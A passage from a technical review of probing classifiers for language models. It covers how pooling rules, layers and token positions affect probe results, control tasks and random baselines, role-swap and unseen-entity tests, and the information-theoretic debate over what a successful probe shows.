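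The best rule's lead of 0.0099 over the plain mean is surprising because the two rules are so similar. The best rule cuts the passage into four nearly equal chunks, averages each chunk and then averages the four results. In a passage of 300 to 500 tokens, each token's weight is within about 3% of its weight in the plain mean. The chunks can be much less equal in the short texts used for two concepts, toxicity and deference, but these could explain the whole lead only if the rule beat the mean by about 0.08 on each.

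The software may also not match the written definitions, because two further rules that are both defined as taking the first token's hidden state scored 0.50 and 0.66. The safest conclusion from the table is that broad averages do slightly better than the last token on this kind of task, and that none of them is clearly best.

Agarwal also compared four methods of finding a concept's direction in the pooled vectors. The simplest subtracts the mean vector of passages without the concept from the mean vector of passages with it. It scored 0.7373, while a method from representation engineering that normalises each pair of passages scored 0.5908. Agarwal concludes that the choice of method matters about nine times as much as the choice of pooling rule.

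The ratio depends on which methods one compares, though. The 0.1465 separates the best and worst construction methods, while the 0.0159 separates the best pooling rule from a popular one. The best and worst pooling rules differ by 0.278, and the two best construction methods differ by only 0.006. A bad choice of either can make a probe much worse, but the reasonable choices differ little.

Agarwal also repeated the tests at three layers of each model. The scores at different layers had rank correlations of 0.961 to 0.990, which Agarwal takes as evidence that the choice of layer does not affect the ranking of the pooling rules. But these correlations cover all combinations of concept and rule, and differences in difficulty between concepts affect the scores far more than differences between most of the rules. The correlations could therefore be this high even if the order of the better rules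 changed from layer to layer.

The hardest concepts were causation, hedging, contrast and legal formality, with below-chance average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.41. Agarwal attributes these scores to limits in what the models represent, but if the information were missing, the scores should be close to 0.5. Most passages with one of these concepts have a near-copy that lacks the relevant words. If one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a probe that has learned the topic will tend to give the test copy the training copy's label, which is wrong. This would explain the scores below 0.5 and make them weak evidence about what the models represent.

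The benchmark tests concepts that apply to a whole passage, not relations between two entities. Academic tone shows in almost every sentence, which is probably why a random token works as well as the last token. The fact that one company bought another may appear in only one clause, and a probe also has to recover which company was the buyer. Good scores on this benchmark don't show that a pooling rule preserves the relation or which entity has which role.

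Averaging over many tokens can also work poorly when the meaning becomes clear only at the end. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. They measured whether captions of similar images had similar vectors. Averaging over the prompt's tokens did no better than using the best single token near its end. They suggest the likely reason is the model's left-to-right attention mask.

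Averaging did help with generated tokens. The average over 128 generated tokens had an alignment score of 0.410, compared with 0.184 for the prompt, and scored higher than any individual generated token. Generating a description therefore seems to make a caption's content easier to read from the hidden states. This does not hold for relations in general, since Niu and colleagues found no consistent gain from adding generated tokens in their system for company links.

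### Choosing tokens and layers together

The best layer also varies with the property being probed. Structural probes for syntax work best in the middle layers of BERT, while the fact probes of Ravfogel and colleagues did best about three-quarters of the way up. In a July 2026 ACL paper, Meyoyan and Del Corro therefore train a probe that can draw on every token and every layer. It pools the tokens within each layer, then pools the resulting layer vectors and applies a linear classifier.

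Three versions were tested on a frozen Llama-3.2-3B. The first uses a fixed mean or maximum, both to pool the tokens within each layer and to combine the layers. The second uses the learned attention from the earlier table, with one set of weights per layer and another for combining the layers. The third uses multi-head attention, which compares tokens with one another before pooling.

| Test | Fixed pooling | Learned attention | Multi-head attention |
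| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic prompts (ToxicChat), F1 | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| ToxicChat after training on other data, F1 | 53.3 | 64.8 | 72.9 |
| Harmful prompts (WildGuardMix), F1 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| Film reviews (IMDB), accuracy | 94.1 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Emotions, accuracy | 69.2 | 84.6 | 87.7 |
| Trained weights | 3,000–18,000 | about 100,000 | about 35 million |

Learned attention helps a lot with emotions but very little with film reviews, where reviewers usually repeat their verdict in a long text. The three versions ranked in the same order on ToxicChat with two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

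Meyoyan and Del Corro attribute the gains mainly to where the probe reads, not to its size. The gain from replacing fixed pooling with learned attention supports this, because the change adds fewer than 100,000 weights. Moving to multi-head attention multiplies the number of weights by about 350, so the probe's own processing could explain much of the gain from that change.

The table also doesn't show that a probe needs several layers, since all three versions read every layer. A direct test would keep the token rule the same and compare the best single layer with all layers. The nearest comparison is with MULI, an earlier method that uses only the model's output scores for the first generated token. This comparison shows that reading all tokens and layers is not always better than reading one well-chosen place, unless the probe can learn which ones to ignore. On WildGuardMix, MULI reached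 83.8 with the same Llama model, more than fixed pooling over all tokens and layers but less than learned attention. On emotions, it was the weakest of the four methods, at 64.1.

Meyoyan and Del Corro also examined the weights that the learned attention gave to each layer and found that no single layer dominated, which is further evidence that the information is spread out. The weight was spread over layers 17 to 28 for prompts correctly classified as toxic, while for those correctly classified as harmless it was mostly on the last two layers, with a smaller share on the starting vectors.

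The formula partly guarantees this outcome, because the tanh prevents any of the 29 layers from receiving more than 21% of the weight, even if that layer contains all the information required for classification. The contrast between toxic and harmless prompts is more informative because the formula does not force it. It suggests the most useful layer can vary between texts.

These probes assign one label to a whole text. A probe for relations would need separate token weights for each entity, and perhaps separate layer weights too, but it could still be fast. Reading a prompt took 26 milliseconds without a probe, 31 with a learned-attention probe and 40 with a multi-head attention probe. Running a separate safety model first raised the total to between 88 and 123 milliseconds.

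### Where a changing situation is stored

Relations often change within a text. If a key is in a chest and someone picks up the key, it is no longer in the chest, even if this is never stated. A probe for the current situation could read the hidden state at the first mention of the key, the last mention of the key, the mention of the chest, or the end of the text.

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) ran an early test of token positions in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. Their probe has a separate part, the localizer, which selects certain tokens for each statement to check, such as "the chest is open", and averages their hidden states. A classifier then compares this average with a vector for the statement and labels the statement true, false, or, if the text doesn't settle it, unknown.

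Li and colleagues used BART and T5, two models whose encoders read the text in both directions. They fine-tuned the models on each type of text, then froze them. In one dataset, the text lists the contents of several beakers, followed by instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The localizer selected the tokens of a beaker's initial description, and the probe used them to predict its final contents. With T5, the probe was right for 75.5% of the beakers. Assuming that nothing had changed was right for 62.7%, and always guessing the most common contents was right for 32.4%.

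In a further test, the probe read one token at a time and was most accurate on the words for the colour of the beaker's liquid. When the localizer selected a token from the description of a different beaker, accuracy fell almost to the 32.4% baseline. The final state of a beaker was therefore stored close to its own first description, at least in a form that this probe could read.

The results were less clear-cut on the second dataset, which came from a text adventure game. Reading an object's state from mentions of another object, such as checking whether the chest is open from the tokens of "old key", lowered T5's accuracy only from 94.6% to 93.2%. The probe worked better on an object's last mention than on its first, recovering the complete situation with T5 in 58.6% of cases compared with 51.5%.

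A probe could read relations such as "the key is in the chest" from the vector of just one of the two objects. With T5, the probe recovered all relations in 55.5% of situations from one object and 54.4% from both. With BART, it did so in 41.4% and 49.6%. An untrained network gave 21.9%. Either object's vector can therefore contain information about the pair, and adding the second does not always improve recovery much.

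**Boxes in newer models.** Most current models read from left to right, so they cannot store a box's final state at the point where the text first describes it. They might instead keep a running record of the whole situation at the most recent token. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* with texts about seven boxes. Each text lists the objects in the boxes, gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

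They trained three sets of linear probes on the hidden state at the final "the", with one probe in each set for each of 100 possible objects:

- A global probe predicts which box the object is in, or that it is in none.
- A local probe predicts whether the object is in the box that the last sentence asks about.
- A mention probe predicts whether the text mentions the object at all.

For objects mentioned in the text, the global probes on CodeLlama-13B stayed below 30% accuracy, compared with about 12% for guessing. The local probes reached nearly 90%. The mention probes also did well, so the final state contains some information about objects in other boxes, but apparently not which box each one is in. The pattern was similar in Llama-3.1-70B.

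Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant facts once the last sentence names a box, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes. This would also explain the results at other positions. Accuracy is misleading here, because a probe that always answers "no" is right for seven of eight objects if only one of them is in the box. At the box numbers inside the instructions, probes for the current contents of that box were right 88% of the time, almost the same as the 89% at the final "the".

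| Position in CodeLlama-13B | Accuracy | Objects in the box that the probe found | "Yes" answers that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box number in an instruction | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the last sentence | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The right-hand columns show a sharp change in the last sentence, only two words after the box number. But even at the final "the", the probes missed more than a third of the objects in the box.

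Tang and colleagues also tested whether the model processes the instructions one after another. If it did, earlier contents of the box should be easiest to read in earlier layers. They trained separate probes for the contents before each relevant instruction and found no such order, so the model seems to combine the instructions in parallel.

The position of the question may therefore matter for relation probes. In the box texts, the question comes last, so the hidden states of earlier tokens can't reflect it. *Relational Probing* puts its list of companies and its question before the article, so the model can gather facts about those companies while processing the article.

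**Drawn graphs.** Some models convert pictures into image tokens and process them together with text tokens. In a March 2026 study of drawn graphs, the edges, or lines between points, became linearly readable only at text tokens, so a linear probe limited to image tokens would have missed them. If the text doesn't list the edges, the text tokens must have received that information from the image tokens, which held it earlier but spread out or in a form that a linear probe could not read.

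### What follows when a probe fails at one position

A probe's failure is not always evidence about the model. In a left-to-right model, the hidden state at the first mention of Box 1 does not depend on later text, so no probe can recover from it what a later instruction will put in the box. A pooling rule that discards order can also guarantee failure, even if the model encodes the relation.

The failure of the global box probes is much more informative, because the mention probes worked on the same hidden states, so those states contained information about the objects. Tang and colleagues also tried the other tokens in the last sentence and the full stop after the final instruction, and the final "the" gave the best results. Together, these tests are good evidence that the two models do not hold a complete, linearly readable list of box contents at the end of these texts.

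They are weaker evidence that the models keep no record of the situation, because a record could be spread over many tokens. Other probes by Tang and colleagues could read from tokens inside an instruction whether that instruction had placed or removed an object, so the pieces of a record were available. A record could also be divided among separate parts of a hidden state, as in *Slot Machines*, and need a different probe.

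The amount of training data may matter too. The researchers used about 5,000 sentences, each mentioning only a small fraction of the 100 objects. A global probe therefore had perhaps a few hundred examples in which its object was in one of the seven boxes. The local and mention probes were trained on the same sentences but had only two labels to learn.

The models also performed below their best with the kind of prompt used for the probes. Llama-3.1-70B listed the exact contents of a box correctly in 26–56% of cases, depending on the number of relevant instructions. Many of the errors involved empty boxes, which the probe experiments mostly left out. With two worked examples in the prompt, it was right in 57–91% of cases. A global probe might do better with that prompt, and a failure would be more interesting because the model would clearly be tracking the boxes somehow.

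A probe with learned attention over all tokens could detect a record that is spread across the text. But its input would also include every instruction, so a sufficiently flexible probe could compute the contents of the boxes itself.

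## Control experiments: how much the probe learns by itself

To measure how much a probe learns by itself, researchers can train it on labels that the language model has no reason to represent.

### Arbitrary labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, made such labels for part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe marks each word as a singular noun, a past-tense verb or one of 43 other types. For each distinct word, they drew one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones, and gave it to every occurrence of that word in the training and test data. If they drew the past-tense verb tag for "cat", every "cat" had that tag. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word from its hidden state and memorise its tag.

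They then compared the probe's two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a test set has 100 words, 90 of which also occur in the training data, and three equally common tags. A probe that memorised every training word would get 90 control tags right and guess about 3 of the other 10 correctly, so the best possible control score is about 93%. Probe A gets 95 real tags and 60 control tags right, for a selectivity of 35 points. Probe B gets 96 and 88, for a selectivity of 8 points. B is slightly more accurate on the real tags, but it can also memorise a tag for almost every word. Since many words nearly always have the same real tag, B could have achieved much of its 96% by memorising them.

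Hewitt and Liang found differences of this size with hidden states from the first layer of ELMo. They also trained probes to find each word's head in the parse tree. For the control, they gave each distinct word one of three arbitrary rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word.

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
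| Tags, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Tags, MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Tags, MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Heads, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Heads, MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

On the tagging task, the large MLP is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe but 21.5 points less selective. Cutting its hidden units from 1,000 to 10 restores much of the selectivity and barely lowers accuracy, so the large MLP had far more capacity than the task required. Dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's values to zero during training, was then the most popular way to constrain probes, but it left the large MLP's selectivity at about 4 points.

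A high control score shows that a probe could have memorised the real labels, but not that it did, so the linear probe's selectivity of 26.0 doesn't measure how much of its accuracy comes from ELMo. Selectivities for different tasks aren't comparable either, because some control tasks are easier than others. The control task for heads was easy enough that the MLP did better on it than on the real task.

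The control for heads also covers only part of what a relation probe might learn by itself. Each of its arbitrary rules depends on one word rather than the two in a real link, so the control doesn't measure how well a probe can learn rules about pairs of words, such as that an article usually attaches to the next noun.

Other researchers have objected to the labels used in control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), which also makes a broader argument about what probing can measure at all, points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, while a control task gives it the same tag everywhere. The best model for such a task simply memorises each word's tag, so the task is a poor imitation of language.

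*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on a control task comes from the probe alone. In its method, the language model itself produces the tag in response to a trained prompt. Other tests in the study suggested that this method learns little on its own, yet it scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points less than on real tags.

A control tag depends on the word's identity, so the control score also reflects how easily a probe can read that identity from the hidden states. In Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers, a linear probe tagged slightly more words correctly from the first layer than from the second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). They suggest that word identities are easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the original word vectors. If so, the first layer's small lead in accuracy is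 weak evidence that it represents parts of speech better.

Control experiments can also assign arbitrary labels by position instead of by word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into a run without the reasoning. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

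### Untrained models and words alone

Memorising a label for each word is one rival explanation for a good score. The other standard comparisons test different explanations by keeping the real labels and changing the probe's input.

| Input to the probe | Rival explanation it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Hidden states from a network with random weights | Any network that mixes neighbouring words would do, trained or not |
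| Word vectors without context | The words alone are enough |
| Random numbers | The probe can fit the labels from unrelated inputs, or the test data have leaked into training |

Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through an untrained network and got 96.3% of the tags right with a linear probe, almost as many as with ELMo's second layer. But selectivity was only 20.6 with the untrained network, compared with 31.4 with the second layer, so the probe probably relied more on word identity with the untrained network. For heads, training also clearly improved accuracy. A bilinear probe found 79.9% of them with the untrained network, 84.5% with ELMo's second layer and 89.7% with its first.

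*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-scanning experiment in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper reports a similar result with BERT. The researchers set all the model's weights to random values, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the hidden states. A simple probe could still predict to some extent whether a sentence was positive. They recommend comparing results with randomised versions of the model as well as with chance. Twenty such versions are enough for a test at the 5% level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

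Hewitt and Liang's untrained network kept the trained word vectors, unlike this fully random BERT, so their comparison isolates the later layers. Ravfogel and colleagues ran a related check for facts by also training probes on the model's starting vectors. These vectors gave some signal, but significantly less than the best layer, so the best layer's probes were not relying only on clues in the names.

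He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, combined several of these controls in a study of Pythia, a family of models with saved copies from throughout training. Their probe predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural after openings such as "The keys to the cabinet". Probes trained on the prompt's words alone or on random numbers stayed near chance. The words helped little because He and colleagues put all prompts that shared a noun in either the training data or the test data, so the probe could not rely on nouns it had already seen. With hidden states from the 6.9-billion-weight model, the probe was already nearly perfect about 0.4% of the way through training. At that stage, the model's own output was still no better than chance at choosing between "is" and "are".

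### Sentences with nonsense words

A trained model might also beat all these baselines by supplying information about meaning instead of grammar. A syntactic probe could link "ate" to "cake" from the words' meanings, without detecting any grammatical relation. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They took English sentences with hand-marked trees and replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words of the same grammatical type. They gave the invented words normal English endings and kept words such as "the" and "of", so the correct trees did not change.

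They trained two probes, the structural probe and the perceptron probe, on ordinary sentences and tested them on both kinds, using BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The perceptron probe computes the same kind of distance as the structural probe, but it is trained only to get the right tree.

With the perceptron probe, the share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that used only context-free word vectors and positions.

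The structural probe's score was the rank correlation between true and predicted distances. A baseline that ignores the words predicts the tree made of the most common links for each sentence length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 (53%), and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017 (77%). GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 for linking each word to the next.

The drop is good evidence that the probes use meaning as well as grammar, and therefore that their scores on ordinary text overstate how much syntax they detect. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell stress that it doesn't show that BERT lacks syntax. Training on ordinary sentences doesn't teach a probe to ignore meaning. A fairer test would also train the probe on nonsense sentences, but they didn't have enough invented words for that. Part of the drop may also come from worse hidden states, since the language models had probably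 never seen the invented words.

BERT's remaining lead also warrants some caution, because trees without directions or types are fairly easy to predict. Five words can form only 125 such trees, compared with over a billion when each link has a direction and one of 36 types.

### Three families of generated sentences

Nonsense words remove most clues from meaning but leave others, especially the distance between words. In 2025, Diego-Simón and colleagues generated 80,000 sentences to study these clues separately. Most belong to three families, each with one to three levels of nesting:

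- Prepositional phrases: "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves"
- Centre embedding: "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves"
- Right branching: "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves"

They also wrote simple sentences with adverbs between subject and verb, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves". The adverbs put more distance between the subject and verb without adding nouns. They trained structural and polar probes on ordinary web text, using BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, then checked whether the predicted trees joined each subject to its verb.

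In the simple sentences, a distance of three words cut accuracy by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's, but a single prepositional phrase caused the polar probe to produce more wrong trees than right ones. In a sentence like "The keys to the cabinet are big", it tended to link "are" to the nearby "cabinet" as well as to "keys". Errors were more frequent when both nouns were singular or both plural, so that either could have been the subject, and when the verb had the wrong form. Errors were somewhat less frequent with BERT, which reads in both directions.

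The cause may lie largely in the training data. Most links in ordinary text join neighbouring words, so a probe can reduce its training error by favouring them.

Accuracy also fell for links deep in the tree. In centre-embedded sentences, the innermost subject and verb are always next to each other, but the probes found this link less often when more clauses surrounded it. Within any one of these sentences, however, deeper links were easier to find than shallower ones because their words are closer together, so distance seems to matter more than depth.

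The probability the language model assigned to each word had little effect on the probes' accuracy. In the generated sentences, accuracy rose slightly when the head was less predictable and fell slightly when the dependent was less predictable. Diego-Simón and colleagues infer that the probes should be more accurate on nonsensical sentences than on long or deep links. This is compatible with the Jabberwocky result, despite the apparent conflict, because an unexpected English word still has a familiar meaning and grammatical category, while an invented word has no meaning and only its ending and position to indicate its category.

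Both probes still did far better than raw distances between hidden states, computed without a trained matrix, and easily beat a baseline that used only the distance between words in the text. Their advantage over the raw distances disappeared for the adjacent pairs in centre-embedded sentences and for links at depth 10 in ordinary text.

Sceptics can fairly object that average scores on ordinary text hide failures on quite simple sentences, and that a preference for nearby words explains part of the probes' success. But proximity alone would do much worse, and unpredictable words barely lower the probes' scores. These results don't show whether the failures come from the probe or the language model. Diego-Simón and colleagues propose training new probes on many long and deep links, which would help answer that question. If those probes succeeded on new sentences of the same kinds, the information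 must already have been available in the hidden states.

### Surface differences between two sets

Many relation probes have to separate two sets of examples, such as related and unrelated pairs. The sets may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the relation. For instance, related companies may appear closer together in an article. One remedy is to measure how well a classifier separates the sets using only these surface differences, then subtract its score from the probe's.

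Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, shows how hard this can be to get right. The problem there is to find out whether a model saw the questions in a benchmark during training. A probe tries to separate the hidden states for those questions from the hidden states for similar questions that the model has not seen. The control is a classifier that uses everything except the computation of the model under test:

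- the average of the starting vectors
- short strings of characters
- simple counts, such as length and punctuation
- the probabilities that an unrelated language model assigns to the text

The probe's excess at layer ℓ is then

excess(ℓ) = accuracy of the probe at layer ℓ − accuracy of the surface classifier

The surface classifier alone was about 85.5% accurate on WikiMIA, a popular test that compares Wikipedia text from before and after a cut-off date. A probe could therefore do very well on this test without detecting any memory of the text. When both sets of text came from the same part of the Pile, a large public collection of training text, the classifier was 49–52% accurate, no better than chance.

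But the subtraction was unreliable. Braun simulated data with no memory to detect, where a sound test at the 5% level should give a false positive about 5% of the time. The false-positive rate was 3% when the control had 96 features and 99% when it had 1,200. With more features to fit, the surface classifier's accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, so the probe's excess over it grew. Selectivity is also a difference between two accuracies, so it can rise for the same reason when the control is weak.

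Braun's solution is to test how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. The test multiplies each layer's accuracy by a weight, with weights that sum to zero, so the surface classifier's score cancels out:

Σ_ℓ w_ℓ · excess(ℓ) = Σ_ℓ w_ℓ · accuracy(ℓ)

Surface differences can also be easier to read in some layers than in others. To correct for this, Braun splits the unseen questions into two groups that differ on the surface, computes the same sum for them and subtracts it.

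This worked well in simulations but less well on real models. The correction depended on a random split, and it varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the quantity it was meant to correct. Only one result on a suitable dataset had looked significant, and its p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for this variation. The method found no reliable sign of memory even in a model trained on the questions 50 times. Even a careful control can apparently add enough uncertainty to leave the original question open.

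### Swapped roles and unseen entities

A probe for a relation must also get the roles right, and a test can check this by swapping the roles while keeping the same words. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) does this with sets of four sentences. The table shows who performs the action in each sentence and the answers from two simple shortcuts.

| Sentence | Correct answer | Always the first noun | Always the doctor |
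| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | doctor | doctor | doctor |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | doctor | lawyer | doctor |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | lawyer | doctor | doctor |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | lawyer | lawyer | doctor |

Each shortcut is right exactly half the time. So is any method that ignores word order.

The study reads probabilities for "doctor" and "lawyer" from the model's hidden states and takes the logarithm of their ratio. The result was +8.75 and +8.37 when the doctor was acting, and −1.00 and −2.38 when the lawyer was. The sign is correct every time, but the scores are clearly skewed towards "doctor". The study attributes this to a stronger signal for the person acting than for the person acted upon. Another possible reason is that doctors treat people for a living. Subtracting the second pair's average from the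 first's removes any constant preference for "doctor" and gives 8.56 − (−1.69) = 10.25.

The choice of words in the test sentences also matters. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) contrasts "the ball was kicked by the boy", where common sense is enough to identify who acted, with "the chef was pushed by the painter", where only the grammar shows this. A probe tested mainly on sentences like the first could score well without reading roles.

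Even on new sentences, a probe can rely on what it learned about individual entities if the same entities appear in the training and test data. Separating the pairs may not prevent this. In one task, He and colleagues asked which of two numbers is greater, and in most of their tests they put all prompts with the same pair in either the training or the test data. But a probe that has learned that 84 is greater than 12 and 30 can guess that it is also greater than 64 without comparing 84 with 64.

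Cao and colleagues use a stricter split for relations between word meanings. If "body" and "leg" form a training pair, no test pair may contain either word or its plural. They therefore have to discard every pair that combines a training word with a test word. If 80% of the words were assigned to training and pairs were formed at random, 64% of the pairs would be available for training and 4% for testing, and the other 32% would be discarded. The split can also leave some relations over-represented in the test data. Ravfogel and colleagues hold out only the subjects of their facts, which discards less data but allows the same answers to appear in both training and test sets.

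Control tasks are of little use when none of the test entities appear in the training data. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses arbitrary labels both for words that appear in training and test data and for word sequences that never appear in both. In the second case, memorising the training labels doesn't help a probe on the test data, so its control score should be no better than chance. Selectivity then adds nothing to an ordinary comparison with chance.

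The company-link system of Niu and colleagues could not pass a test with unseen entities in its present form, because its relation head stores a separate trained vector for each company. Researchers could still test it by swapping names. If the head reads the relation from the text, exchanging "Apple" and "Qualcomm" throughout an article should roughly swap the Apple-to-Qualcomm and Qualcomm-to-Apple scores. If the scores barely changed, the link would have come mostly from what the system had stored about the two companies.

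## Theoretical arguments: what follows from a successful probe

A relation probe can label every new example correctly, pass the usual controls and still compute the relation itself rather than read it from the hidden states. Suppose Mary and John each vote yes or no on a proposal, and the hidden state at each name stores that person's vote. Call Mary's vote a and John's b, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. The relation to detect is whether they agree, which is given by the product ab, equal to +1 if the votes match and −1 if they differ.

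A linear probe on the two joined vectors computes u·a + v·b + c and answers "agree" if the result is positive.

| a | b | ab | Linear score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | u + v + c |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −u − v + c |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | u − v + c |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −u + v + c |

The top two scores must be positive and the bottom two negative, but each pair adds up to 2c. As with the married couples earlier, no weights can satisfy both conditions, so a linear probe gets at most three cases right. With u = v = 1 and c = −1, for example, it fails only when both people vote no.

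A bilinear head computes a·W·b, and with W = 1 it gets all four cases right. But the head itself multiplies the two votes, a and b. The hidden states contain only the separate votes, and the model may never have compared them.

The controls described so far would not reveal this. The head would work for people who were not in its training data, as long as the model stored their votes in the same way. It has only one weight, so it could not memorise arbitrary labels for pairs of names, and its selectivity would be high.

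If the model had compared the votes, it might have written their product into the hidden state at the later name. A linear probe could then read the agreement from that single state, which would be much better evidence that the model had combined the votes. If the probe failed, that would prove less, because a later layer might still compare them.

### Information that was already in the text

Belinkov's review of the field's early years, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), describes the usual inference from a probe: if it performs well, the model has learned information relevant to the property. The review also describes training a probe as a way to estimate mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

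I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

T is the label and R is the hidden states. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. For example, if two yes/no votes are equally likely to take any of their four combinations, whether they agree has an entropy of 1 bit. Either vote alone gives 0 bits of information about whether they agree, and both together give 1 bit.

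In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues show that this definition leads to an awkward result. A model computes its hidden states from the text S, and no calculation can add information about T that its input lacks. This is the data-processing inequality:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

Now assume that two different texts never produce exactly the same hidden states. This is a mild assumption, because a vector of real numbers has far more possible values than there are texts. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the text from the hidden states, so the inequality also holds in the other direction:

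I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S)

BERT's hidden states for a sentence must contain exactly as much information about a relation, such as who pushed whom in "Mary pushed John", as the sentence itself does. The same is true of almost any network with random weights.

The argument also bears on how large a probe should be. A probe's average loss in bits, H_q(T | R), cannot be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so

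I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

The better the probe, the closer the right-hand side is to the true value. In the voting example, a linear probe trained to minimise its loss gives both answers a probability of one half, so the estimate is 0 bits. With the bilinear head, the estimate can get arbitrarily close to the correct value of 1 bit.

Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex, because a weaker probe underestimates the information in the hidden states. They reject the question of whether a probe has found a structure or learned the task, since mutual information does not distinguish between the two. They also object to penalising probes for memorisation, because learning individual words is a large part of knowing a language.

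The recommendation undermines the purpose of probing, as its proponents recognise. A perfect probe would measure how much the text determines the label, so the result would be the same for every model.

Their experiments show how far real probes are from this ideal. The probes predicted the type of grammatical link between two words from the words' hidden states in a multilingual version of BERT. In English, the labels had an entropy of 4.48 bits. Probes on word vectors without context left 1.00 bits of uncertainty and probes on BERT left 0.45, a difference of 12% of the label entropy. In ten other languages, the difference was between 1% and 9%.

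They conclude that BERT adds little to a simple baseline. For English, whether the gain is small depends on what it is divided by, because BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that the baseline had left. For Turkish, BERT removed only about 4% of that remaining uncertainty.

In part-of-speech tagging, BERT scored slightly below the baseline in six of the eleven languages. Its true mutual information could not be lower than the baseline's, because a hidden state determines which word it belongs to. The probes evidently had trouble extracting the word's identity from limited training data, so the estimates partly measured how accessible the information was.

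### Ease of extraction

The main reply to the information-theoretic argument is that an early layer can do something useful without adding information in the formal sense, by turning a relation into a form that later layers can read easily. Mutual information doesn't measure how hard information is to extract. For example, the number 8,633 fully determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but most people would need a while to find them. This difficulty matters for a language model because it has a fixed number of layers in which to produce the next token. Pimentel and colleagues themselves urge researchers to define ease of extraction more precisely.

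*Conditional probing* (2021) uses a definition that depends on a chosen family of probes, V:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T | R) is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family V can reach when predicting T from R. Computation can create usable information. For example, if V contains only linear probes, the two votes provide 0 bits of usable information about agreement, but this rises to 1 bit if the model adds the product of the votes to one of the hidden states.

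The method also gives the probe a baseline B, such as word vectors without context, and measures how much the hidden states add to it:

H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

For links between companies, B could contain the starting vectors of both names. If a probe could already predict from these vectors that Apple and Qualcomm do business, that prediction would not be credited to the hidden states.

The result still depends on V. Bilinear probes can extract the full bit from the votes whether or not the model has compared them. The optimiser and the initial weights can also affect a probe's score, so *DirectProbe* (2021) examines the arrangement of the hidden states without training a classifier, and measures the distances between regions with different labels. The four combinations of votes form a square with equal labels at opposite corners, so no straight line separates the two labels. This analysis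 avoids an arbitrary choice of probe, but it still measures how easy a relation would be to extract, not whether the model extracts it.

Experiments with models trained on scrambled text bear on the dispute over probe size. *Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021) describes one in which researchers pretrained RoBERTa on sentences with their words out of order. A dependency probe could still decode parse trees from the models with considerable accuracy. It even had some success with a model trained on words drawn independently of each other. That model had no sentence structure to learn from, so much of the probe's success must have come from information about individual words and from the probe's own training.

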